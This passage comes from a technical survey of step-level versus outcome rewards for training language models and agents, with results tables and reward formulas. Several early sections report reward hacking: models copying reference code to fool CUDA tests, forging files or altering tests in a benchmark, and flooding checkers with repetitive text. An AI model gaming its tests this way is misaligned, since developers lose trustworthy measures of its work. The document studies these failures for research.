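Program tests leave more room for exploits than numerical answers do. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task supplied a reference program written with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The score was

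$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \dfrac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} & \text{if the output is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *T* is the running time. Models found ways to trick the tests, for example by copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel. A copy that runs as fast as the original would score 1.3, while a genuine kernel at half that speed scores 0.8. Baronio and colleagues added strict rules to detect such cases, including a requirement that the code really use CUDA.

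With those rules in place, training on results raised the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%, and the average speed from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the reference. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model exploited the tests and failed to learn, which fits the idea that reward hacking is most likely when a model rarely solves the task legitimately.

The same project shows that an accurate step check can also mislead. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding code that merely compiled or ran. A computer can verify both exactly, but the model began to produce kernels that compiled without being correct.

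Rewarding a correct final answer can also reinforce bad text in the response. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs with both process and outcome rewards, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. Counting these responses as wrong did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

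*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often trained models take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The benchmark gives models multi-step computer tasks where they can find stored answers, forge intermediate files or alter the tests. Among 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained mainly on answer checks.

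DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning on results can teach a general habit of exploiting tests, but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in all of their post-training.

Closing loopholes, for example by keeping the grader's files out of the model's reach, reduced exploits by 87.7% with no loss in task success. However, some models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks used them more often on harder versions.

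A model may also keep its tendency to exploit a reward after the reward is fixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model trained on a reward with three kinds of loophole. When the researchers closed two of them, the model concentrated on the third. Training on the true reward cut the rate of exploits to 3%, but when the flawed reward returned after 80 updates, the rate reached 25% within 22 updates, compared with 164 the first time.

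### Testing the grader on what training produces

A developer choosing between a step grader and an answer checker for a given task needs to know how often each is wrong on the outputs that training produces. A fixed test set cannot measure those error rates. Cheng and colleagues' PRM had the best published score on ProcessBench when they tested it, but the policy exploited it in every run that used it alone.

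The practical alternative is to check new outputs throughout training with a method that does not supply the reward. Cheng and colleagues recorded the answer checker's results even in runs that trained only on the PRM, so they could see the failure at update 270, when step scores rose and the number of correct answers fell sharply. On tasks without known answers, people or a separate model would have to judge a sample of the outputs.

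Such a sample should concentrate on high-reward attempts, since training reinforces those. If reviewers examine 100 of them and find none that the grader passed wrongly, the true rate of false passes at that moment is probably below 3%. They would have to repeat the check often because the rate can change quickly. In the empty-phrase example, the phrase's share of all attempts grew from 5% to 56% in two rounds, and Cheng and colleagues' run with repetitive answers collapsed within five updates.

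## Agents that search, call tools and act over many turns

Crediting individual steps has helped agents more than it has helped models that solve mathematics problems, at least in the best recent experiments. Models with 2 to 30 billion parameters gained roughly four to ten points when researchers added credit for single turns to an outcome reward. But the form of the credit matters greatly. When the same researchers tested other people's step-credit methods, more than half of the results were worse than with the outcome reward alone.

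### What changes when steps are actions

An agent works in turns. In each turn the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a click, and the environment returns a result. Deciding where a step ends was one of the difficulties that led DeepSeek to drop PRMs, but an agent's step ends when the environment responds. Training updates the model only on the text it wrote, not on the search results or web pages it received.

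A program can also check some actions by their effects, such as whether a database query runs or produces an error message. Scoring an action by rollouts requires researchers to restore the situation before the action and let the model continue from there several times. They can do this in a simulator, but it is harder on a live website and impossible once an agent has sent an email.

Agents are harder to train for two other reasons. First, their tasks can be very long. The search agents trained in *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) could make up to 60 tool calls before answering, so an early search may lie beyond the critical horizon. Second, the result also depends on things the agent doesn't control. The right product may be sold out, or a site may require a password the user never supplied.

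### When the work is good and the task still fails

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a grader for web-browsing agents that gives each attempt two separate grades. The process grade is the share of points the agent earns on a list of criteria that a language model writes before seeing the attempt. The outcome grade is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

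If an agent finds the right product but a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart, it gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. The same applies when an item is out of stock or a business has closed. The agent loses process points for avoidable faults, such as choosing the wrong product, claiming success without evidence or giving up after one failed attempt.

The two grades differ often. The table shows the share of attempts that passed on three benchmarks, for GPT-5 and for Fara-7B, a much smaller model:

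| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own grader | Process grade | Outcome grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

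In every row, the pass rate was 8 to 24 points higher for process than for outcome. WebVoyager's own grader, shown in the first column of figures, passed about twice as many of Fara-7B's attempts as the new outcome grade did. Judging the result of a browsing task is much less certain than comparing a number with a known answer, so an outcome reward for such tasks can be as open to exploitation as a step reward.

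People also find process harder to grade. Rosset and colleagues measured how well human annotators agreed with each other when grading 106 attempts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. The new grader agreed with people about as well, at 0.58 for outcomes and 0.43 for process.

The study didn't train any agent on these grades, but we can infer their likely effect on GRPO. If a login wall stops every attempt in a group, there is no outcome signal. If an obstacle stops only some attempts, perhaps because a site shows a CAPTCHA at random, the good actions in the blocked attempts lose probability, and a reliable process grade would remove that noise.

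### Gains that come with extra labels

The most direct comparison of the two rewards for search is also one of the hardest experiments to interpret. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model called ReasonRAG to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. They compared it with Search-R1, which also learns when and what to search for. Search-R1 trains with GRPO and receives a reward only for a correct final answer (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

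The step data for ReasonRAG came from GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI. For each question, GPT-4o explored a tree of possible searches, extracts from documents and answers. A program scored each step by sampling *k* continuations:

$$Q = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i \, \alpha^{n_i}$$

Here *v*_i is the correctness of the answer that continuation *i* reaches, *n*_i is its total number of steps, and α is a constant of at most 1 that discounts long routes. If α is 0.9, a correct answer counts for 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five.

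The researchers took 13,289 pairs of next steps from these trees, each with a better and a worse step, covering 4,603 questions. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better step more likely relative to the worse one. Both steps in a pair follow the same beginning, so this method avoids the problem caused by adding up Q-values along a trace.

All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column is the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference on five benchmarks:

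| Training | Questions used | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% |
| Imitation of the better steps | about 5,000 | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward | 5,000 | 21.3% |
| Outcome reward | 10,000 | 32.0% |
| Search-R1 (outcome reward) | 90,000 | 32.8% |
| ReasonRAG (step preferences) | about 5,000 | 34.5% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues emphasise that ReasonRAG beat Search-R1 with about one-eighteenth as many questions. But the outcome-trained model had almost reached Search-R1's score after 10,000 questions, so the saving is closer to a factor of two. The question count also leaves out the many attempts GPT-4o made at each question.

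The training methods also differed in more than the type of reward. ReasonRAG learned by DPO from a fixed set of steps written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, while the outcome-trained models learned by reinforcement learning from their own attempts. Imitating GPT-4o's better steps helped very little, so access to its text doesn't explain the gain by itself. A cleaner control would use DPO on pairs of complete GPT-4o attempts, one with a right answer and one with a wrong one. Without that control, ReasonRAG's 2.5-point lead over the model trained on 10,000 questions could come from the step scores, the algorithm or the use of GPT-4o.

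Labelled tool calls raise a related question, which is how much credit a partly correct step should get. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained small models with GRPO on 4,000 examples. They split longer tasks into single steps, put the earlier conversation in the prompt and compared the model's tool calls with the correct ones. Their finest reward gives separate credit for the name of the tool, the names of its parameters and their values. With *M* as the points earned and *M*_max as the most available, the score is

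$$6\,\frac{M}{M_{\max}} - 3$$

Suppose the correct call has three parameters. The tool name is worth 1 point, the set of parameter names 1 point and each value 1 point. A call with one wrong value earns 4 points out of 5 and scores 1.8 on a scale from −3 to 3. Under the coarsest reward, which requires an exact match, the same call gets the lowest score.

On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use, the two rewards gave these accuracies:

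| Model | Finest reward | Coarsest reward | Finest, multi-turn tasks | Coarsest, multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 36.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 51.4% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 36.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Partial credit helped all three models overall. For the smallest one, much of the gain came from recognising when none of the available tools was relevant. It did so 56% of the time with the most fine-grained reward and 12% with the coarsest. On tasks with several turns, partial credit made little difference, and all three models nearly always failed.

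*ToolRL* doesn't compare process rewards with outcome rewards, though it is sometimes read as evidence for process rewards. Both versions of its reward score one step at a time against a known correct call, and neither depends on whether the whole task succeeds.

### Steps that a database can run

Database queries allow a closer comparison, because each part of a query can produce a visible result. In *Reward-SQL*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their model writes a query as a chain of named subqueries. To find the cricketers with the highest average runs per match in a season, it selects the season's matches, adds up each player's runs, counts each player's matches and divides the runs by the matches. A model that wrote the whole query at once joined an unnecessary table and so counted some runs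 more than once.

The researchers first taught the model this format with about 52,000 example solutions. They then trained a PRM, which saw the output of each subquery, to predict the share of continuations that would reach the right result. During GRPO training, every step received the outcome reward plus a weighted sum of the PRM's scores from that step onward.

Such a total can favour extra steps, as it did in mathematics. In a sample of 500 example solutions, 37% contained redundant subqueries. The weights are meant to counter this by discounting steps where the model was less certain of its next words. The discount was slight, with an average weight of 0.47 for solutions with redundant steps and 0.50 for the others, but training stayed stable.

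On the development set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, the results were:

| Training | One answer | Best of eight, chosen by the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Example solutions only | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| Then GRPO with the outcome reward | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| Then GRPO with outcome and step rewards | 66.0% | 68.7% |

Both GRPO runs started from the same model and used the same settings, so the 3.4-point difference is better evidence than the ReasonRAG comparison. A separate table in *Reward-SQL* gives a difference of 2.2 points for the same two rewards (61.8% and 59.6%). The step reward still had the benefit of the PRM and the rollouts used to build it. The outcome reward was also a weak baseline, since the model trained with it ended up slightly worse than before reinforcement learning.

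Using the PRM to choose among eight answers raised accuracy by 4.2 points without any reinforcement learning, more than the 2.8 points gained by training with the PRM. Step-reward training added only 1.3 points once the PRM chose the answers, so the two gains overlap.

Arctic-SQL, which was trained with outcome rewards, did better in unfamiliar fields than Reward-SQL, which was trained with process rewards. With one answer per question, Arctic-SQL averaged 44.4% on scientific and medical databases, compared with 40.2% for Reward-SQL. On reworded questions about familiar kinds of database, Reward-SQL scored 76.4% and Arctic-SQL 75.1%. The models started from different versions of Qwen, so the type of reward may not explain either result.

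### Credit for getting closer to a known answer

Step scores can also come from the correct answer, without a judge, a PRM or extra rollouts. After each tool call, Tao and colleagues use a frozen copy of the model from before training to measure the probability of the correct answer, given everything the agent has read so far. A useful page should raise this probability.

Let *S*_k be the question and everything up to tool call *k*, and let *y*\* be the correct answer, with |*y*\*| tokens. The remaining gap *g*_k and the credit δ_k for the call are

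$$g_k = \epsilon - \frac{1}{|y^*|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid S_k), \qquad \delta_k = \log \frac{g_{k-1}}{g_k}$$

where π_ref is the frozen copy and ε is a small constant. Halving the gap always earns log 2, or about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the useful text appears when the agent opens one. The method therefore averages the credit for each call with the credit for the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Some invented figures show the effect:

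| Tool call | Gap afterwards | Immediate credit | Credit with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4.0 | | |
| Search that lists good links | 4.0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Open a relevant page | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Open a misleading page | 2.5 | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Open the page with the answer | 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Scoring each step partly by the steps that follow it gives a useful search some of the credit it deserves. It also gives credit for opening a misleading page, only because the agent opened a better one next.

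The immediate credits add up to log(4.0/0.5), or 2.08, which depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise the total by adding useless calls. The total of true advantages also depends only on the first and last values, but the last value is the actual reward, whereas here it is how predictable the answer is to a frozen model. An agent trained only on these credits could collect pages that contain the answer and then give a different one.

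This is why the turn credit has to remain an addition to the outcome reward. Tao and colleagues give each token the full outcome advantage plus a smaller share of the turn credit. As they increased the weight of the turn credit, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.6%, then fell to 34.5% and 31.1% at the highest settings. The longest look-ahead window did worse still, at 28.9%, below the 30.0% that GRPO reached without turn credit.

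Those figures are for Qwen3-4B on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The training questions, tools and outcome reward were the same for every version:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 30.0% |
| Plus the raw change in log-probability | 32.4% |
| Plus the change relative to the remaining gap | 34.6% |
| Plus the log-ratio credit | 35.5% |

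The turn credit raised accuracy from 29.5% to 34.0%, averaged over this benchmark and three others that use the open web. A model with 30 billion parameters improved from 32.5% to 38.1%. Each result comes from one training run, so the ranking of the three kinds of turn credit is uncertain, but the turn credit beat GRPO on all four benchmarks and at both model sizes.

The method needs a short, known answer. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that writes a report, because many different texts would be acceptable.

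### Extra rollouts or better-placed credit

Scoring steps by rollouts gives the training algorithm more attempts to learn from, so results could improve even if credit assignment doesn't. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PROVER, looks for the few turns that determined whether an attempt succeeded or failed.

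The method works on groups of eight attempts in which one, two or three succeeded. A judge model compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and picks a segment of up to four turns that may have been decisive. The researchers then test the segment instead of using the judge's opinion as the reward. They restore the environment to its state just before the segment, let the policy continue eight times, and do the same from just after it. If the success rate is higher after the segment, they add the difference to the outcome advantage of the segment's tokens.

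Suppose two of the eight original attempts succeeded. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If two of the eight continuations from before the segment succeed and six of the eight from after it do, the success rates differ by 0.5. The decisive turns then get an advantage of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rest of the attempt keeps 0.75.

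This estimate is rough because it uses only eight continuations. PROVER also ignores negative differences, so random errors can only add credit. A segment that has no effect still gets an average bonus of about 0.09 if the policy succeeds a quarter of the time.

The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models on household tasks in a text simulator, on shopping tasks and on questions that require searching. One control gave GRPO as many extra attempts as PROVER used for its continuations. Another kept PROVER's continuations but chose the segments at random:

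| Training | Average success, 2B model | Average success, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with the same number of extra attempts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Extra credit for random segments | not reported | 59.7% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Neither extra attempts nor extra credit in random places helped, so the gain of four to five points depends on the judge choosing the right turns. On search questions, 62.5% of the segments chosen by the default judge had a positive difference, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen segments.

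PROVER still brings in outside information through its judge, which was GPT-5.4 mini by default. A stronger judge didn't improve the results. The average was 62.4% with the full GPT-5.4 and 62.8% with Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers ran themselves. These differences between judges are nearly as large as some of the gains over GRPO. The published error ranges come from repeated tests of each trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

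PROVER added modest overhead. For the 4B model, it generated 2% to 17% more text per update than GRPO, and the judge cost between 4 and 11 cents.

### Judging a turn on several counts

A single grade for a turn can hide that the turn was good in one respect and bad in another. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to remove a song from every playlist. In one turn, the agent removes the song from one playlist but overlooks another that it has already seen, so it makes progress but also misuses information it already has.

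In ProCAP, a judge model with 27 billion parameters labels each turn separately for progress, use of earlier information and compliance with the task. Fixed rules then turn the labels into credit:

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Progress: made, none, or lost | 0.5, 0, −0.6 |
| Earlier information: used well, partly used, or misused | 0.3, 0, −0.6 |
| Compliance: minor departure | credit can't exceed −0.2 |
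| Compliance: violation of a core requirement | credit can't exceed −0.9 |
| Action produced an error | credit can't exceed −0.1 |
| Same failed action repeated | credit can't exceed −0.5 |

A turn's credit is its largest positive value plus its most negative one, subject to the limits, so the playlist turn gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. A program detects errors and repeated failures, so catching a crash doesn't depend on the judge. Progress can never offset a breach of a core requirement, such as acting without authorisation. The algorithm subtracts the group's average credit from the turn's credit and adds the result to the outcome advantage.

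Zhong and colleagues tested ProCAP on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and on two collections of office and technical tasks called ClawGym and PinchBench. The overall average was 46.3% with GRPO and 50.4% with ProCAP for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 55.2% and 65.1% for a 9-billion-parameter one. On PinchBench, whose tasks were not used in training, GRPO left both models slightly worse than before training, while ProCAP improved them by 3.4 and 6.5 points.

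Small changes to the judge's input had large effects. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where a scenario counts as complete only if the agent finishes every task in it:

| What the judge sees besides the current turn | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge (GRPO) | 49.4% | 29.7% |
| Five earlier turns, with the agent's reasoning | 51.5% | 37.9% |
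| Five earlier turns, without the reasoning | 51.3% | 33.8% |
| Five earlier and five later turns, with the reasoning | 49.7% | 29.2% |
| Five earlier and five later turns, without the reasoning | 54.5% | 36.9% |

With one of these inputs, the step reward did no better than GRPO. Zhong and colleagues suspect that ten turns of wordy reasoning distract the judge from the turn it is supposed to assess. A developer who tried only that input would have concluded that step rewards don't work on this task.

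### Where the gains come from

The comparisons differ in what the step reward had that the outcome reward lacked:

| Comparison | Gain in points | Other advantages of the step-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG, against an outcome reward with twice the questions | 2.5 | steps written by GPT-4o, different algorithm |
| Reward-SQL, against GRPO | 2.2 or 3.4 | a PRM trained on extra rollouts |
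| TRACE, against GRPO | 4.5 and 5.6 | none beyond further use of the known answer |
| PROVER, against GRPO with extra attempts | 5.8 and 4.6 | a judge that chooses the segments |
| ProCAP, against GRPO | 4.1 and 9.9 | a larger judge that labels every turn |

TRACE and PROVER give the best evidence that credit assignment itself matters. TRACE uses no labels or models that the outcome-trained agent lacked, and PROVER rules out extra rollouts as the explanation. The choice of algorithm still accounts for part of one TRACE result. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 36.4% with GRPO, 39.7% with GSPO (another outcome-only algorithm) and 42.6% with turn credit, so switching to GSPO gave about half of the improvement. Across all four benchmarks, however, GSPO gained less than a point.

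All of these gains come from researchers testing a method of their own. The same papers also tested older step-credit methods, and those results are less flattering. Each cell gives the average score of the step-credit method and then that of GRPO:

| Method | How it assigns credit | Tested by | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | compares actions taken in the same state | Tao and colleagues | 26.5, 29.5 | 29.7, 32.5 |
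| GiGPO | compares actions taken in the same state | Jung and colleagues | 55.5, 54.1 | 59.9, 60.1 |
| SPO-tree | branching rollouts | Jung and colleagues | 42.4, 54.1 | 60.4, 60.1 |
| SPO-chain | rollouts from fixed points | Jung and colleagues | 50.5, 54.1 | 60.6, 60.1 |
| CriticSearch | a judge labels actions good or bad | Jung and colleagues | 54.3, 54.1 | 62.3, 60.1 |
| G2PO | values states that several attempts share | Zhong and colleagues | 40.5, 46.3 | 53.7, 55.2 |
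| TRIAGE | a judge gives each turn one label | Zhong and colleagues | 44.5, 46.3 | 59.7, 55.2 |

GRPO did better in eight of the 14 comparisons, although a few of the differences are tiny. The researchers had little reason to favour either side, since both were baselines for their own method. But the way they adapted some of the older methods may have hurt those methods' results. For example, Jung and colleagues applied SPO-chain only to successful attempts and divided each into at most three segments, because the original version would have needed too much computation for long tasks.

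GiGPO and G2PO depend on different attempts reaching the same state. That happens often in a small simulated house but rarely in an open-ended search, where the agent reads different pages in each attempt. Consistent with this, GiGPO beat GRPO on the household tasks at both model sizes but trailed it on average in Tao and colleagues' search experiments. The two judge-based methods beat GRPO in three of four comparisons. A judge can assess a turn that no other attempt has repeated, and it also adds another model's knowledge.

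None of the experiments separates the effect of the judge's information from the effect of assigning it to particular turns. A control for ProCAP could average the judge's credits over each attempt and add that average to the outcome reward as a single score. The reward would then reflect the judge's rating of the whole attempt, but not which turns earned it. If most of the ten-point gain remained, the judge's information would explain it better than turn-level credit does.

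## Combining step rewards with outcome rewards

In the agent experiments with the clearest gains, researchers kept the outcome reward and added credit for individual turns. The two rewards are easy to add together, but a failed attempt with high step scores can then rank above a successful one with low step scores. Researchers try to prevent this by adjusting the weights, by using step rewards that cancel out over a whole trace, or by using the answer checker's result to determine when step scores count. The last approach has the best results so far, though only on mathematics and with small models.

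### Weighted sums

Palandye and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with mixtures of their two rewards:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here *R*_process is the share of steps that match the reference solution, and *R*_outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Weight on the process reward (λ) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% |
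| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |

Accuracy falls as the process weight falls, except that it is higher with no process reward than with a small one. With a process weight of 10%, the model solved about 59 fewer of the 1,319 test problems than with the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflict, but they did not test this. The 10% mixture stayed behind the other versions during training, so a single bad checkpoint doesn't explain the result. But they trained each version only once, so it could be due to a bad run.

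The weight λ also matters less in GRPO than it appears to. If every attempt in a group fails, the outcome terms are all 0 and only the process terms differ. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales those differences to the same size whether λ is 0.1 or 0.9. Even with a 10% weight, the process reward therefore fully determines the advantages in such groups. This explains how a small weight can have a large effect, but not why the effect was harmful.

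Adding a little outcome reward to the process reward seems to have improved the reasoning traces. On the 45 questions that Palandye and colleagues examined closely, 60% of the traces were logically valid with λ at 0.9, compared with 22% for the process reward alone. The traces were also closer in length to the reference solutions.

If the process weight is too high, a wrong answer can earn more reward than a correct one. Suppose one attempt at the marble problem deals out the marbles in rounds: 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15; 15 − 5 = 10; 10 − 5 = 5; 5 − 5 = 0; three rounds, so 3 each. Every step is correct, but only three of the six results (24, 15 and 3) appear in the reference solution, so the process reward is 0.5. The late-slip trace gives the wrong answer, but two of its three results match, so its process reward is about 0.67.

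| Attempt | Process reward | Outcome reward | Total, λ = 0.9 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing in rounds (right answer) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Late slip (wrong answer) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

When λ is 0.9, the wrong answer gets the higher combined reward. In general, a wrong attempt outranks a right one when its process reward is higher by more than (1 − λ)/λ. This threshold is about 0.11 when λ is 0.9. When λ is 0.5 or less, the threshold is at least 1, so a wrong attempt can't outrank a right one if process rewards lie between 0 and 1.

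This protection disappears if the algorithm adds up step scores instead of averaging them, because the total then grows with the number of steps. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, six well-scored steps could earn more reward than a correct answer.

### Step rewards that cancel out

*Potential-based shaping* adds step rewards that can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the method long before anyone trained language models this way. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a score for the situation reached so far, and rewards each step for the change in it:

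$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Here *s*_t is the problem plus the first *t* steps, and γ is a discount on later rewards, usually 1 for language models. When γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the intermediate values do in a sum of advantages, so the sum over the trace is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} F_t = \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 at the end of every trace, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀). This value depends only on the problem, so all attempts at the same problem lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

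For the marble traces, let the potential be an estimated chance of success. It starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.7 after "4 × 6 = 24". It then rises to 0.9 after "24 − 9 = 15" or falls to 0.1 after "24 − 9 = 16". The rewards below include the outcome reward at the last step:

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lucky | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.9 | 0.4 |
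| Late slip | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Each total is the outcome reward minus 0.6. In the lucky trace, the false line immediately reduces the reward, but the last line restores the full amount. Shaping can therefore help a policy find good results, but it can't correct an answer check that accepts unsound work.

#### Which step scores qualify

The potential doesn't need to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any potential, even one that changes during training, as long as it is 0 at the end of each finite task. A developer can therefore use PRM scores or rollout scores safely by rewarding each step only with the change in score and setting the final score to 0. The advantages that Jia and colleagues proved safe are a special case where the potential is the value under some policy μ.

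Most other step rewards fail the condition:

- Raw correctness scores, and sums or averages of them, aren't differences at all. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a single bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt ranks highest.
- Gao and colleagues' Delta rule uses differences, but they add up to the PRM's score for the first step. A policy can raise that score by opening with a line that the PRM likes.
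- The turn credits in TRACE cancel too, but their final value depends on what the agent has read.

Ng and colleagues also proved that adding a reward of any other form can make a worse policy look best unless more is known about the task, though it won't necessarily do so on a given task.

#### Why the guarantee is hard to keep

The same cancellation limits how much shaping can teach. With shaping, the return of step *t* works out as

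$$R - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

The potential in this formula is fixed before the policy writes step *t*. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average. If no attempt ever succeeds, *R* is always 0, and the average update from the shaped returns is also 0. Strict shaping therefore doesn't give a policy gradient method the missing signal on problems the model never solves.

When each attempt gets a single reward, as in the outcome version of GRPO, shaping has no effect because it adds the same constant to every attempt, and subtracting the group mean removes it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies shaping to whole responses, which produces a bonus for the quality of the finished reasoning. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove this bonus because the final potential isn't 0, but the bonus contains no information about individual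 steps.

Practical methods therefore use the formula without its guarantee. *T2SPO* (2026) rewards an agent for reducing its predicted distance from the goal, but it also rescales the rewards and omits some, and acknowledges that the guarantee no longer applies. *TACO* (2026) uses the theorem only to justify the form of its tool-use reward, because GRPO's normalisation breaks the theorem's exact conditions. Kim and Yun use an ideal potential, which rises along an error-free proof and collapses at the first error, only as a guide to how a good tactic score should behave.

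The difference between paying for progress and paying for position still matters without the proof. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, trained agents that inspect images, call visual tools and store what they find for later. Each task has a graph of subgoals, and a program marks a subgoal as complete only when its evidence is valid and everything it depends on is complete. The potential is essentially the share of completed subgoals, with some credit for retrieving the right records. If *e*_t is 1 when action *t* is an error and |*V*| is the number of subgoals, the reward is

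$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - \frac{e_t}{|V|}$$

A mistake costs as much as an average subgoal earns. Losing a subgoal and completing it again brings no net progress.

The alternative is to give the agent a reward equal to the current potential after every action. Suppose a task has ten subgoals and twelve actions, and the agent completes one subgoal at the third action. That subgoal earns 0.1 once under the reward above, but under the alternative it earns 0.1 after each of the ten actions from the third to the last, or 1.0 in total. An agent that completes subgoals early can therefore earn most of its reward without making further progress.

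Rewarding changes in potential raised task completion by 3.2 percentage points over rewarding the current potential, a difference of 16 out of 500 episodes. The gap was larger in the comparison with an outcome reward, where a 7-billion-parameter model completed 60.0% of 200 tasks with ViStep-RL and 48.5% with GRPO on final answers. But the step reward came from a program that was given every subgoal and the evidence each required, so it had much more information than the answer check.

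### Letting the answer checker decide first

Potential-based shaping adds step rewards that cancel out when summed over a full solution, so the outcome reward still determines which policy is best. Outcome-first methods limit what step scores can influence, so that a high score for fluent steps can't easily make up for a wrong answer.

#### Comparing wrong attempts with each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called PROGRS. It works on a group of attempts at one problem:

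1. An answer checker marks each attempt, and the algorithm calculates the usual GRPO outcome advantage.
2. A PRM scores every step. The algorithm averages the scores in blocks of three steps, with a penalty for blocks where they vary sharply, to get one process score *S* per attempt.
3. For each wrong attempt, the algorithm subtracts the average process score of all the wrong attempts. Correct attempts keep their scores unchanged.
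4. The algorithm adds the result, multiplied by a weight, to the outcome advantage.

In symbols, the advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i, \qquad \tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \text{mean}(S \text{ of the wrong attempts}) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

In one example, the model had to find the largest value of an expression in four variables. It assumed without justification that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The working looked orderly, and the PRM gave it 0.736. The other wrong attempts also scored well, and subtracting the whole set's average of 0.643 reduced the bonus to 0.093.

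The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used only the answer checker. All versions in the table wrote eight attempts per problem, and the figures are averages over ten runs:

| Reward | MATH | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 68.4% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
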